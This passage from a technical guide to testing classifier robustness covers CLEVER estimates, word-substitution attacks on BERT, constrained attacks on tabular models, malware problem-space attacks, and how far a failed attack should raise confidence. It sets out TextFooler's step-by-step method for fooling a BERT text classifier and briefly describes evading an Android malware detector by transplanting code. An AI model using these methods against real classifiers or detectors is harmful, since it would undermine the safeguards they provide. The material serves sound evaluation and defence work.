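The score is below the distance found by the attack in the first three rows, as a lower bound should be, but above it in the last two, once by more than a factor of two. An attack distance cannot be smaller than the true distance, so the scores in those two rows were too high for at least some of the images.

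Weng and colleagues also compared the ℓ2 score with the Carlini–Wagner distance on individual images for the ImageNet models. The score exceeded the distance on at most 4% of the images for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and on 15% to 25% for Inception-v3, depending on which wrong label the attack targeted. They note that most of these differences were fairly small. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate for these models, but a tester could not use it as a guarantee for any single image. The percentages are minimum error rates, since a stronger attack might have shown more scores to be too high.

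Under ℓ∞, the distance used in the sign claim, no score on the ImageNet models exceeded the attack distance, but the scores were very small. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network without a defence, the average score for any wrong label was 0.002, while the best attack needed a distance of 0.018. Such a score may be a valid lower bound, but it is too low to be very useful.

CLEVER scores did better at comparing versions of the same network. Bounded ReLU, a defence that caps the values inside the network, reduced the average ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 from 0.072 to 0.045 and the Carlini–Wagner distance from 0.195 to 0.159. Defensive distillation raised both figures. Distillation makes a network extremely confident, which had misled earlier attacks, but CLEVER uses the raw label scores. Multiplying all the label scores by 100 also multiplies the margin and the gradient by 100, so the CLEVER score stays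 the same.

### Goodfellow's staircase

CLEVER avoids the problem of extreme confidence, but other forms of gradient masking can still distort its scores. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a counterexample. It adds a first step to a fragile network, rounding every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. An ordinary 8-bit image passes through this step unchanged, so the network's decisions on such images stay the same. But the rounding function has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. CLEVER therefore computes only zero gradients and scores the network as if it were constant. For the sign image above, the score would rise from 0.40 to its maximum of 5, although an adversarial example would still exist at a distance of roughly 0.31.

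A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so a defender of CLEVER could object that the theory does not apply to it. Goodfellow answers this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. If the ramps take up one part in 10^12 of each step, 512,000 samples of a sign image have only about a 0.2% chance of including a value on a ramp. The theorem still holds for this network because the true L is enormous and the true lower bound is almost zero, but CLEVER's estimate of L is wrong.

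Goodfellow writes in the abstract that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He adds that rounding turns every function on a computer into a step function, and that units inside a network can saturate until their computed slope is exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect when this happens, so someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

### The reply, and what remains of the objection

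Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answer in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a white-box tool for people who know how their network processes its input and can therefore get around the staircase with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They also reject the argument about computer arithmetic. CLEVER calculates its slopes from the network's formulas through backpropagation, not by comparing outputs at two nearby points, so rounding does not normally make them zero.

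Weng and colleagues tested the repair on a large ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing. One cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG. With preprocessing, the network's repaired scores were 19% to 28% lower than without it. They conclude that neither step makes the model more robust, and that the repair resolves Goodfellow's concern.

The repair works for the staircase, but Goodfellow's original objection already allowed that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it and get a reasonable estimate. The remaining disagreement is about masking that the user doesn't know about, for which the reply offers no general solution. An assessor who receives a score from a supplier would have to look for hidden masking as an expert would when preparing an adaptive attack.

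The repaired score also covers only the network behind the preprocessing, not the whole system. With 3-bit colour, all values from 32/255 to 63/255 become 32/255, while 64/255 stays the same. Raising a single value in the image from 63/255 to 64/255, a change of about 0.004, therefore moves the network's input by 32/255, or about 0.125. This is more than 0.102, the average repaired score for the easiest wrong label. Because such a small change can move the input further than the score covers, the inequality behind CLEVER does not guarantee the robustness of the whole system.

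The reply also introduces a second-order score, which uses the curvature of g as well as its slope. Let b be the gradient norm at the image itself and h the largest curvature within the radius. The bound is then the smaller of R and:

(−b + √(b² + 2h · g(x))) / h

With a margin of 2.0, a slope of 4.0 and a curvature of at most 2, the formula gives 0.45. It applies only to networks without sharp bends, which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires the largest curvature, which CLEVER again estimates from samples. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units, the second-order score averaged 0.036 for a random wrong label, compared with 0.049 for the ordinary score and 0.264 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the most likely wrong label, the second-order score was higher than the ordinary score on 82% of the images. Neither version is clearly better, and both have the weakness of relying on sampled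 estimates.

### Using the score in a test

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library that includes CLEVER, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still presents it as the way to estimate local Lipschitz constants with extreme value theory. ETSI calls the CLEVER score a "lower boundary", but the score is only an estimate of a lower bound and is not guaranteed to be one.

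Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the best attack may mean that a stronger attack exists. The gap can help testers choose which images to attack next, but it can also arise because the bound is loose, as with the bend at R = 0.3. A score above a known attack distance is more informative, because it proves that the estimate of L is too low. The tester should then distrust the scores of similar images as well. If many scores equal R, the gradients may be zero, and the tester should check for gradient masking before drawing any conclusion.

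The score can also help a development team compare versions of a model if all versions use the same radius, sample size and preprocessing. It should not determine whether a product passes, because a supplier could raise it by adding a rounding step that does not improve robustness or by choosing settings that miss the steep regions. A test file that includes CLEVER scores should therefore state the distance measure, R, the number and size of the batches, any substitute for the gradient, and the smallest attack distance for the same images.

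The supplier of the sign classifier hopes CLEVER can determine whether the 51 images with neither a proof nor an adversarial example are robust. The tester computes their ℓ∞ scores with R = 8/255 and gets values from 0.4/255 to 2.3/255. All are below the limit of 4/255, so they would not show that the images are robust even if they were true lower bounds. Scores above 4/255 would not have settled the question either, and the images remain undecided.

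## Testing text, tabular and other discrete inputs

Every attack on the sign classifier so far has changed colour values by small amounts. That does not work on products that read words, database records or computer programs. Suppose the same supplier also sells a program that labels drivers' written reports about road signs as urgent or not urgent.

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector. The gradient shows which way to move the vector to raise the loss, but almost no point in that direction corresponds to a word. Rounding the vector to the nearest word can undo the attack or produce a quite different sentence. Rounding usually changes an image much less, because neighbouring colour values in an image file are only 1/255 apart.

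Distance is also harder to define for text. Changing "now" to "not" alters one letter but can reverse the meaning of a report, while a paraphrase can alter every word and keep the same meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable in the way two images can be. An image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after a pixel change of 4/255, but changing one word in a report can change its correct label from urgent to not urgent.

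### Replacing words until the label changes

A common attack on text classifiers swaps words for near-synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe one called TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the label scores:

1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's score falls. Skip function words such as "the".
2. Propose substitutes. For the top-ranked word, take up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Drop any whose cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is below 0.7.
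3. Filter for grammar and meaning. Keep a substitute only if it is the same part of speech and a separate network rates the new text as similar enough to the old one.
4. Search. If any remaining substitute changes the label, return the one that keeps the text most similar. Otherwise, make the swap that lowers the correct label's score most and move on to the next word.

The table shows the results for BERT, a widely used language network from 2018.

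| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

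Much of the attack's effect depends on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random instead, accuracy on the single sentences fell only to 68.3%. The search is also greedy and never goes back to try a different substitute for an earlier word, so it can miss a combination of swaps that would have worked.

### Many published examples break their own rules

Jin and colleagues asked people to check 100 of the altered film-review sentences. The labels people gave to the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1. But some substitutions were poor. One sentence had a man "testify the ransom money" to another instead of showing it.

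Morris and colleagues got a much less favourable result by asking a stricter question. They argue that people may call two sentences similar just because few words differ, so they asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4, the score at which people on average agree that the meaning is the same. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

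They group the rules that a text attack may have to follow into four kinds:

- The text keeps its meaning.
- The change adds no grammatical errors.
- The new text overlaps enough with the old one, for example in its letters.
- A reader would not suspect that anyone had altered it.

TextFooler and GeneticAttack often broke these rules too. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of real and altered sentences told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

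Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters, raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and adding a grammar checker. The attack's success rate on BERT fell sharply.

| Texts | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
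| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The word filter caused most of the drop. Removing it raised attack success on the single sentences from 10.6% back to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

The filters also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but with the same filters GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, at 12.0% against 10.6%. It also needed about 160 times as many queries. A laboratory that compares two text attacks therefore has to use the same filters for both. It should also read the thresholds from the code, because Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's word threshold as 0.5, not 0.7.

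Later work also found that word-substitution attacks often change a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust!* that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed failed to preserve the meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of the texts BeamAttack altered kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. BeamAttack used a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

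*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that a new attack cut one news classifier's accuracy from 91.57% to 56.89%, while the better of two rival attacks cut it to 73.93%. But the new attack changed 13.1% of the words, about twice as many as that rival, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from a better search.

### Why an invalid example breaks the upper bound

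The upper bound from an attack holds only if the attack stays inside the allowed set. If a tester counts successes outside that set, the measured figure may be too low as well as too high.

Suppose the report classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test reports correctly, and TextFooler changes the classifier's label on 600 of those 900. Counting every success gives a robust accuracy of 30%. People then read the 600 altered reports and find that the original label is still correct for only 250. The other 350 successes don't count, so measured robust accuracy rises to 65%.

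This 65% is an upper bound, but probably a loose one. The attack stopped as soon as it changed the label, so it did not keep searching for a valid example on those 350 reports. The tester bans the bad substitutions and reruns the attack on the 350 reports. It finds valid examples for 90 of them, which lowers the bound to 56%.

A filter can also be too strict. If it rejects valid substitutions, the attack searches only part of the allowed set, though the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The low success rates in the table from Morris and colleagues therefore overstate BERT's robustness to meaning-preserving changes in general. They note that attacks by careful paraphrase remained untested.

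Validity also depends on the task. In one of the 2026 examples, a rival attack replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in a news item. That changes a fact but not the topic, so it could be a fair test of a topic classifier but an unfair test of a fact checker. In an opposite example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

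People are still the best judges of validity, provided they rate the inputs before anyone knows the attack's score. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people rated whether rewritten personal statements still followed from summaries of the originals. Before scoring the attack, the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human rewrites but kept all 278 written by language models. Language models can evidently write plausible paraphrases now, so a test limited to synonyms leaves out an attack that is easy to run.

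Using a language model as the judge is faster. *LBA* (2026), which presents a text attack for small query budgets, used GPT-4o to check its altered film-review sentences. The sentences scored 66.2% on a measure of preserved meaning and 38.0% on fluency, and four rival attacks scored lower on both. Even by this check, many of the examples would not be valid evidence against a classifier.

### When every version can be tried

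The supplier and the tester can avoid most disputes over validity by agreeing before the test on a list of allowed substitutes for each word. The list replaces ε in the claim, and a program can check whether an altered text is allowed.

It also makes the allowed set finite, and sometimes small. If a report has five changeable words with eight substitutes each, every word has nine options, including the original. That makes 9⁵ = 59,049 versions. The tester can run all of them through the classifier, and the result is exact. If none changes the label, the classifier is robust on that report, with no further search needed. (The classifier must always give the same answer to the same text.)

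A report with twenty changeable words and nine options for each, including the original, has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. At 100,000 versions a second, checking them all would take almost four million years, while checking every version of the five-word report takes less than a second. If the claim allows at most three of the twenty words to change, only 596,001 versions remain, and checking them takes about six seconds. Limiting the number of swaps can therefore make it feasible to check every version, which gives an exact result instead of an upper bound.

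The list of allowed substitutions has to be based on the original text. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that GeneticAttack could replace the same word repeatedly, so the meaning could drift further each time. One swap could also change which other swaps were allowed. They banned repeated substitution and drew up the list from the original text alone.

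Their analysis of a 50,000-word vocabulary shows how far such drift can go. When they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Proofs over lists of substitutes

Jia and colleagues tested film reviews in which each word had up to eight substitutes. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions, and one had 10²⁷¹. Testing every version individually is impossible, but a verifier can sometimes check them all at once.

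In interval bound propagation, the verifier takes the smallest and largest value among the allowed words for each number in a word's vector. If "good" is (0.9, 0.2) and its only substitute "fine" is (0.5, 0.6), the first number lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. The verifier carries these ranges through each layer of the network and checks, as with images, that the correct label always gets the highest score. Together, the ranges cover more than necessary because they include points such as (0.5, 0.2), which belong to no word.

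Jia and colleagues trained networks to make these ranges tight and compared them with networks trained in other ways. They attacked each network with a genetic search over the same substitutes.

| Training of the film-review classifier | Robust accuracy measured by the attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| For provable robustness | 75.0% | 74.2% |

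For the last network, the true robust accuracy on these 1,000 reviews lies within a range 0.8 percentage points wide. The proofs took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same method to swapped characters as well as synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method's ranges grow exponentially with network depth and become useless for BERT. It also reports that a different method certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. All these proofs cover only the listed substitutions, so a paraphrase can still fool a certified classifier.

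### Records with rules between their fields

Banks, hospitals and security companies often use models that read tables, with one record per row. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules for a valid record into four types:

- Some fields are immutable, such as those that the lender fills in on a loan application.
- Each field has a lower and an upper bound.
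- Each field has a type. It may hold any number, only whole numbers, or one of a few categories.
- Some fields depend on others. The name of a website's host, for instance, cannot be longer than the full web address.

If an attacker can change only categorical fields, the tester may be able to try every valid record, as with a short text. Three fields with 10, 5 and 4 options allow only 200 records. Numeric fields usually require a search instead.

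*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines the attack as a search for the smallest change that causes an error and obeys the rules. The rules can make this distance much larger. The linear classifier from earlier sections, s = 3x₁ − x₂, has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 to its boundary at (0.4, 0.4). Suppose x₂ is always a copy of x₁. With ε = 0.3, PGD moves to (0.1, 0.7), where the score is −0.4 and the label is wrong, but no such record can exist. Setting x₂ equal to x₁ gives (0.1, 0.1), with a score of 0.2 and the right label. The attacker has to lower both values together, so the true distance is 0.4.

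### Attacks that follow the rules

If adversarial records no longer fool a model after they are corrected to be valid, the model is not necessarily robust. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a network that detects malicious internet domains, starting from 412 malicious domains it had classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label for 98% of them, but the altered records had inconsistent fields. In one record, a single computer made 233.56 connections to the domain, but the average per computer was 59.94, when the two figures should have been equal. After Chernikova and Oprea corrected the dependent fields, only 2 of the 412 records still fooled the network.

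The paper's own attack follows the rules at every step. It finds the field with the steepest slope, changes it, and immediately recalculates every field that depends on it. If the total change is too large, it halves the step and tries again. It succeeded on 98.3% of the domains.

The robustness measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack depends entirely on whether the tester counts invalid records as successful attacks. If they are counted, the network is robust on about 2% of the domains, which happens to be close to the result of the better attack. The correct method is not to count them, but the network then appears robust on all the domains, which is a valid but useless upper bound on its robustness.

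An attack can also produce unrealistic records if the list of rules is incomplete. Chernikova and Oprea give 233.56 as the correct number of connections in their repaired version of the record above, although connections come only in whole numbers. In another example, the attack raised the age of a domain's registration from 349 to 3,616. If those are days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this problem and suggest making the field immutable if the wait is impractical.

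*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced two more general attacks. CPGD is a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule. MOEVA is a genetic search that keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and favours those that come closest to causing an error, change the least and break the fewest rules.

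*Constrained Adaptive Attack* improves the first of these, calling the new version CAPGD, by adding AutoAttack's automatic step size, a second start from a random point and a repair after every step. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then the slower genetic search on the records where CAPGD fails. The table shows robust accuracies for four networks, with invalid records counted as failed attacks.

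| Task and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | Genetic search | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loan applications, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

A tester who used only CPGD would have called all four networks robust. In the third row, even the improved gradient attack finds no adversarial examples, while the genetic search finds one for every record. For an image classifier, that pattern would suggest gradient masking. Here, the 360 rules for botnet traffic may block most steps in the gradient's direction.

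The result in the last row may reflect real robustness or another failed search. Another botnet network, RLN, kept 94.0% accuracy under CAA, but its accuracy fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of rounds in the genetic search, and to zero with ten times as many. The STG network's accuracy held up even with ten times as many rounds.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five tasks. For models with standard training, results from attacks that ignored the rules had no relation to results from attacks that followed them, so a buyer could not use results from rule-ignoring attacks even to rank products. Clean accuracy was no better a guide to robustness. Two phishing detectors with clean accuracies of 93.6% and 93.3% had robust accuracies of 8.9% and 58.0%.

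All the malware detectors in the benchmark kept at least 92% accuracy, but Simonetto and colleagues seem to go too far in calling them completely robust. The records have 24,222 fields, a very large space for a genetic search, and the RLN result shows how much a longer search can matter.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and the genetic search to newer models, large networks pretrained for tables. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adapts black-box attacks designed for images. One of these attacks produced invalid values in a category field when run without constraints. Adding the constraints kept the records valid and took little extra time, so a laboratory has little reason to leave them out.

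*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports an attack on loan data that is about as effective as earlier ones and stays much closer to the rules the data must follow. It measures violations as a sum of squares, which is useful for comparing attacks. But a bank's software may reject an application that breaks a rule only slightly, so a conformity test needs a yes-or-no answer for each record, with a stated tolerance for rounding.

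### From changed features to a working program

A malware detector usually reads a list of features that another program has extracted from a file. An attacker has to change the file itself, and there may be no working file with the features the attack requires. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the lists of features the feature space and the real objects, such as files, the problem space.

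Pierazzi and colleagues studied DREBIN, a detector for Android apps whose features record whether an app contains certain permissions, web addresses and pieces of code. Suppose an attacker working in feature space finds that adding a particular function call would make a malicious app look harmless. The call needs valid parameters and other supporting code, which bring in features the attacker did not choose. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They may help or hurt the attack, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance.

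An altered app must also meet four conditions:

- The attacker can actually make the change, for example by adding code without removing any.
- The app still does what it did before, which the attacker checks with automated tests.
- The app looks plausible to a human analyst.
- The change survives ordinary processing. An unused permission is easy to add, but a program that strips unused permissions will remove it.

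Pierazzi and colleagues met these conditions by cutting working code out of harmless apps and transplanting it into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and each took only a few minutes to make on average.

They also prove that a successful change in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for an attack with a real object. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can set every feature to any allowed value, which is nearly true of the pixels in an image file. The claim for the sign classifier is about image files, so the tester could ignore the distinction between feature-space and real-object attacks. The tester could not ignore it for a claim about painted or printed road signs, because an attacker who alters a sign cannot set each pixel of the camera's picture separately.

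The theorem is useful to a supplier who has proved that no allowed change to the features fools the detector. No real file can then fool it either, provided the allowed changes include the side effects. A proof that covers changes to at most ten features does not apply to a transplant that changes fifty, and an attacker hiding malware has no reason to keep that number small.

To refute a claim about a detector's robustness to altered apps, an attack must produce a working app, because a changed list of features refutes only a claim about lists of features. The laboratory should therefore build the altered app, run it to confirm that it still does its damage, and pass the finished file through the whole detector, including the step that extracts the features.

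## How much a failed attack should raise confidence

A test can find too few adversarial examples to refute the claim, whether the product processes images, text or apps. For example, the sign classifier had 627 survivors before the expert's attack, above the pass mark of 600. How much confidence did that result justify at the time?

### Sampling error and search error

Sampling error arises because the tester used 1,000 images, not every sign a car might meet. If the images are a random sample, ordinary statistics can handle this. With 627 survivors, the share of all sign images that would survive the same attacks is at least about 60.1%, at 95% confidence. The classifier would therefore have passed even if the claim had been about signs in general. (The claim as written concerns only these 1,000 images, so it has no sampling error.)

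Search error occurs when attacks miss adversarial examples. It always makes the model look more robust than it is, and no confidence interval of this kind covers it. The 60.1% is a limit on the share of images that survive these attacks, and some of those images may not be robust. After the expert's attack, 571 images survived, so the search error was at least 5.6 percentage points.

More test images reduce only the sampling error. If the tester had used larger samples, and the same 62.7% had survived the standard attacks and 57.1% the expert's, the gap of 5.6 percentage points would have remained.

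| Test images | Lower limit on the share surviving the standard attacks | Search error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.1% | At least 5.6 points |
| 10,000 | 61.9% | At least 5.6 points |
| 100,000 | 62.4% | At least 5.6 points |

With 100,000 images, the tester would have a very precise figure that is still far too high.

The leading CIFAR-10 model with the MeanSparse component also looked more robust at first than it was. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps. Better search for adversarial examples alone has since lowered that figure to 73.10%. This drop of about five points is larger than the sampling error, which is less than one point either way on the 10,000-image test set.

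A failed test is easier to generalise than a pass because a tester can attach an ordinary confidence limit only to a failure. The 571 images that survived the expert's attack give an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about 59.7% on accuracy under that attack for signs in general. If the attack missed any adversarial examples, true robust accuracy is lower still, so the limit holds for that too.

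### What a pass does to the odds

A failed attack does not prove that a model meets the required standard, but it can change the probability that it does, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) says of attacks that "a failure says nothing about the property", which is correct if the assessor wants proof.

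Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is below the mark. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that a model below the mark passes anyway. A model that meets the mark always passes, because no attack can find an adversarial example that doesn't exist. After a pass:

P(below the mark) = p · m / (p · m + 1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 200 models are below the robustness threshold, and the attacks miss 60% of those. Then 60 models below the threshold pass, along with all 100 of the others. A model that passes has a 60 in 160 chance of being below the threshold, or 37.5%, compared with 50% before the test. If the attacks miss only 10% of the models below the threshold, the chance falls to 10 in 110, or about 9%.

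| Probability below the mark before the test | After a pass, miss rate 60% | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 70.6% | 54.5% | 28.6% |

The starting probability matters as much as the miss rate. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the default assumption should be that a new defence is not robust, just as mathematicians assume a claimed proof of a famous theorem is wrong until they have checked it. An 80% starting probability that the defence is not robust may be reasonable for an unusual defence, but it is probably too pessimistic for ordinary adversarial training.

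The size of the claim also affects p. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations of training. Their own model reached 74% with more than 10^21 operations. If a supplier reports 85% after a modest training run, an assessor should suspect a flaw in the test before accepting the result.

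Bartoldson and colleagues also found that about 10% of the images altered by AutoAttack no longer fit their original label. Under a claim that covers every change within ε, these still count as errors, even though people would also label the images differently. This is a reason to choose ε carefully.

Using a single miss rate for all bad models also obscures large differences between them. If passing requires 60% robust accuracy on the 1,000 images, a model whose true robust accuracy is 59.9% passes if the attacks miss one vulnerable image, while a model at 30% passes only if they miss 300. A pass is therefore stronger evidence against a large shortfall than a small one, unless masked gradients have stalled the attacks, which can make them miss hundreds of images at once.

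### Where a miss rate could come from

One source of evidence is the record of defences that looked robust until someone found a better attack. The automated search by Yao and colleagues lowered AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy by at least 3 points on 10 of 24 defended models. The sign classifier passed by only 2.7 points, so a 3-point error would have turned its pass into a fail. On RobustBench, however, only four of roughly a hundred CIFAR-10 entries have lost more than 0.4 points since their AutoAttack test.

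These records suggest very different rates, 42% and 4%. The 24 models include some unusual defences of kinds that RobustBench excludes. Both figures give the share of all models whose robustness AutoAttack overstated, so neither is strictly m, the share of models below the mark that pass.

Past cases may also be a poor guide to a new product. Researchers tend to attack defences they expect to break, and they rarely publish failed attempts. Suppliers know the old attacks and may have tuned their models against them.

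Planted adversarial examples give a miss rate for the model under test. In the sign example, the attack missed 2% of the planted examples. It had also broken 323 of the 950 images that the classifier read correctly, so a 2% miss rate would mean that it had overlooked about seven more. The expert found 56 that it had overlooked, so the real miss rate was at least 56 out of 379, or 15%. The estimate was too low because the planted examples did not reproduce the weakness that had limited the attack.

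The planted-example test caught 11 of the 13 weak evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues examined. With so few cases, the share of weak evaluations it misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

It therefore seems best to treat m as a judgement and show the result for a range of values. With even starting odds and a miss rate between 10% and 60%, the probability that the sign classifier was below the mark despite passing was between 9% and 37.5%.

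### Attacks that fail together

If three attacks each miss 60% of bad models, and their failures are independent, all three miss only 21.6%. But attacks often fail for the same reason. Suppose half of the bad models have a flaw that defeats every gradient attack, and each gradient attack misses 20% of the rest. One gradient attack then misses 60% of bad models, and adding more can lower that to 50% at best.

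| Gradient attacks passed | Probability below the mark, independent failures | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 33.3% |

Both columns start from even odds. With the shared flaw, the probability that the model is bad never falls below one third, however many gradient attacks the tester runs. Suppose the tester follows three gradient attacks with a different kind of attack, which the flaw doesn't affect and which misses 20% of all bad models. If that attack also fails, the probability drops from 33.5% to 9.2%.

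The sign classifier had withstood two runs of AutoAttack and 40 restarts before the expert's attack. Counting these as 42 independent pieces of evidence would have made a wrong verdict look almost impossible. It is also not reassuring when different attacks break the same images, because they may have found every vulnerable image or may all be missing the same ones. The tester can learn more by choosing attacks that differ in loss, use of gradients and starting points, and by asking what single fault could make them all fail.

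### Bracketing the truth with a proof

A sound proof has no miss rate, so a proof and an attack together bound true robust accuracy from below and above, as *LiST* (2026) notes. The verifier certified 520 of the sign images and 571 survived the expert's attack, so true robust accuracy on the sample lies between 52.0% and 57.1%. Before the expert's attack, the range was 52.0% to 62.7%, which included the 60% pass mark. If the verifier had certified 600 images, it would have proved the claim.

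For signs in general, sampling error widens the range to between about 49% and 59.7%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

A low certified figure may only reflect a weak proof method. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the figure can also be low when the model is easy to prove things about. A linear classifier's inputs, for example, may lie so close to the decision boundary that the proofs cover only tiny changes to them.

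Proof software can also contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe one program that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of digit images at ε = 1.58 under ℓ2, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance. A common cause of such errors, they explain, is that one standard method for computing a classifier's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. Many certificates divide the classifier's margin by this constant, so if the program stops early, the constant is too small and the certified distance is too large. Attacking the certified images as well is a sensible precaution.

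### How far proofs lag behind attacks

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy against the strongest published attacks at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 41.78% at the same limit, using extra training images from an image generator. Three years later, the highest figure in a comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* is 40.39%, from a specialised design, and the best ordinary network reaches 35.84%. The best accuracy measured by attacks is therefore about 32 points higher than the best certified accuracy.

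The usual ℓ2 limits for certification and for attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. *Raising the Bar* certified 69.05% at ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, while Bunzel lists a best AutoAttack score of 87.28% at ε = 0.5.

The 32-point gap is between different models, so it is not a margin of error for either. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also gives both bounds for the same networks, which were trained to make proofs easier. The last column shows networks of the same design with ordinary adversarial training.

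| Images and ε (ℓ∞) | Trained for proofs, certified | Trained for proofs, AutoAttack | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 98.97% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% |

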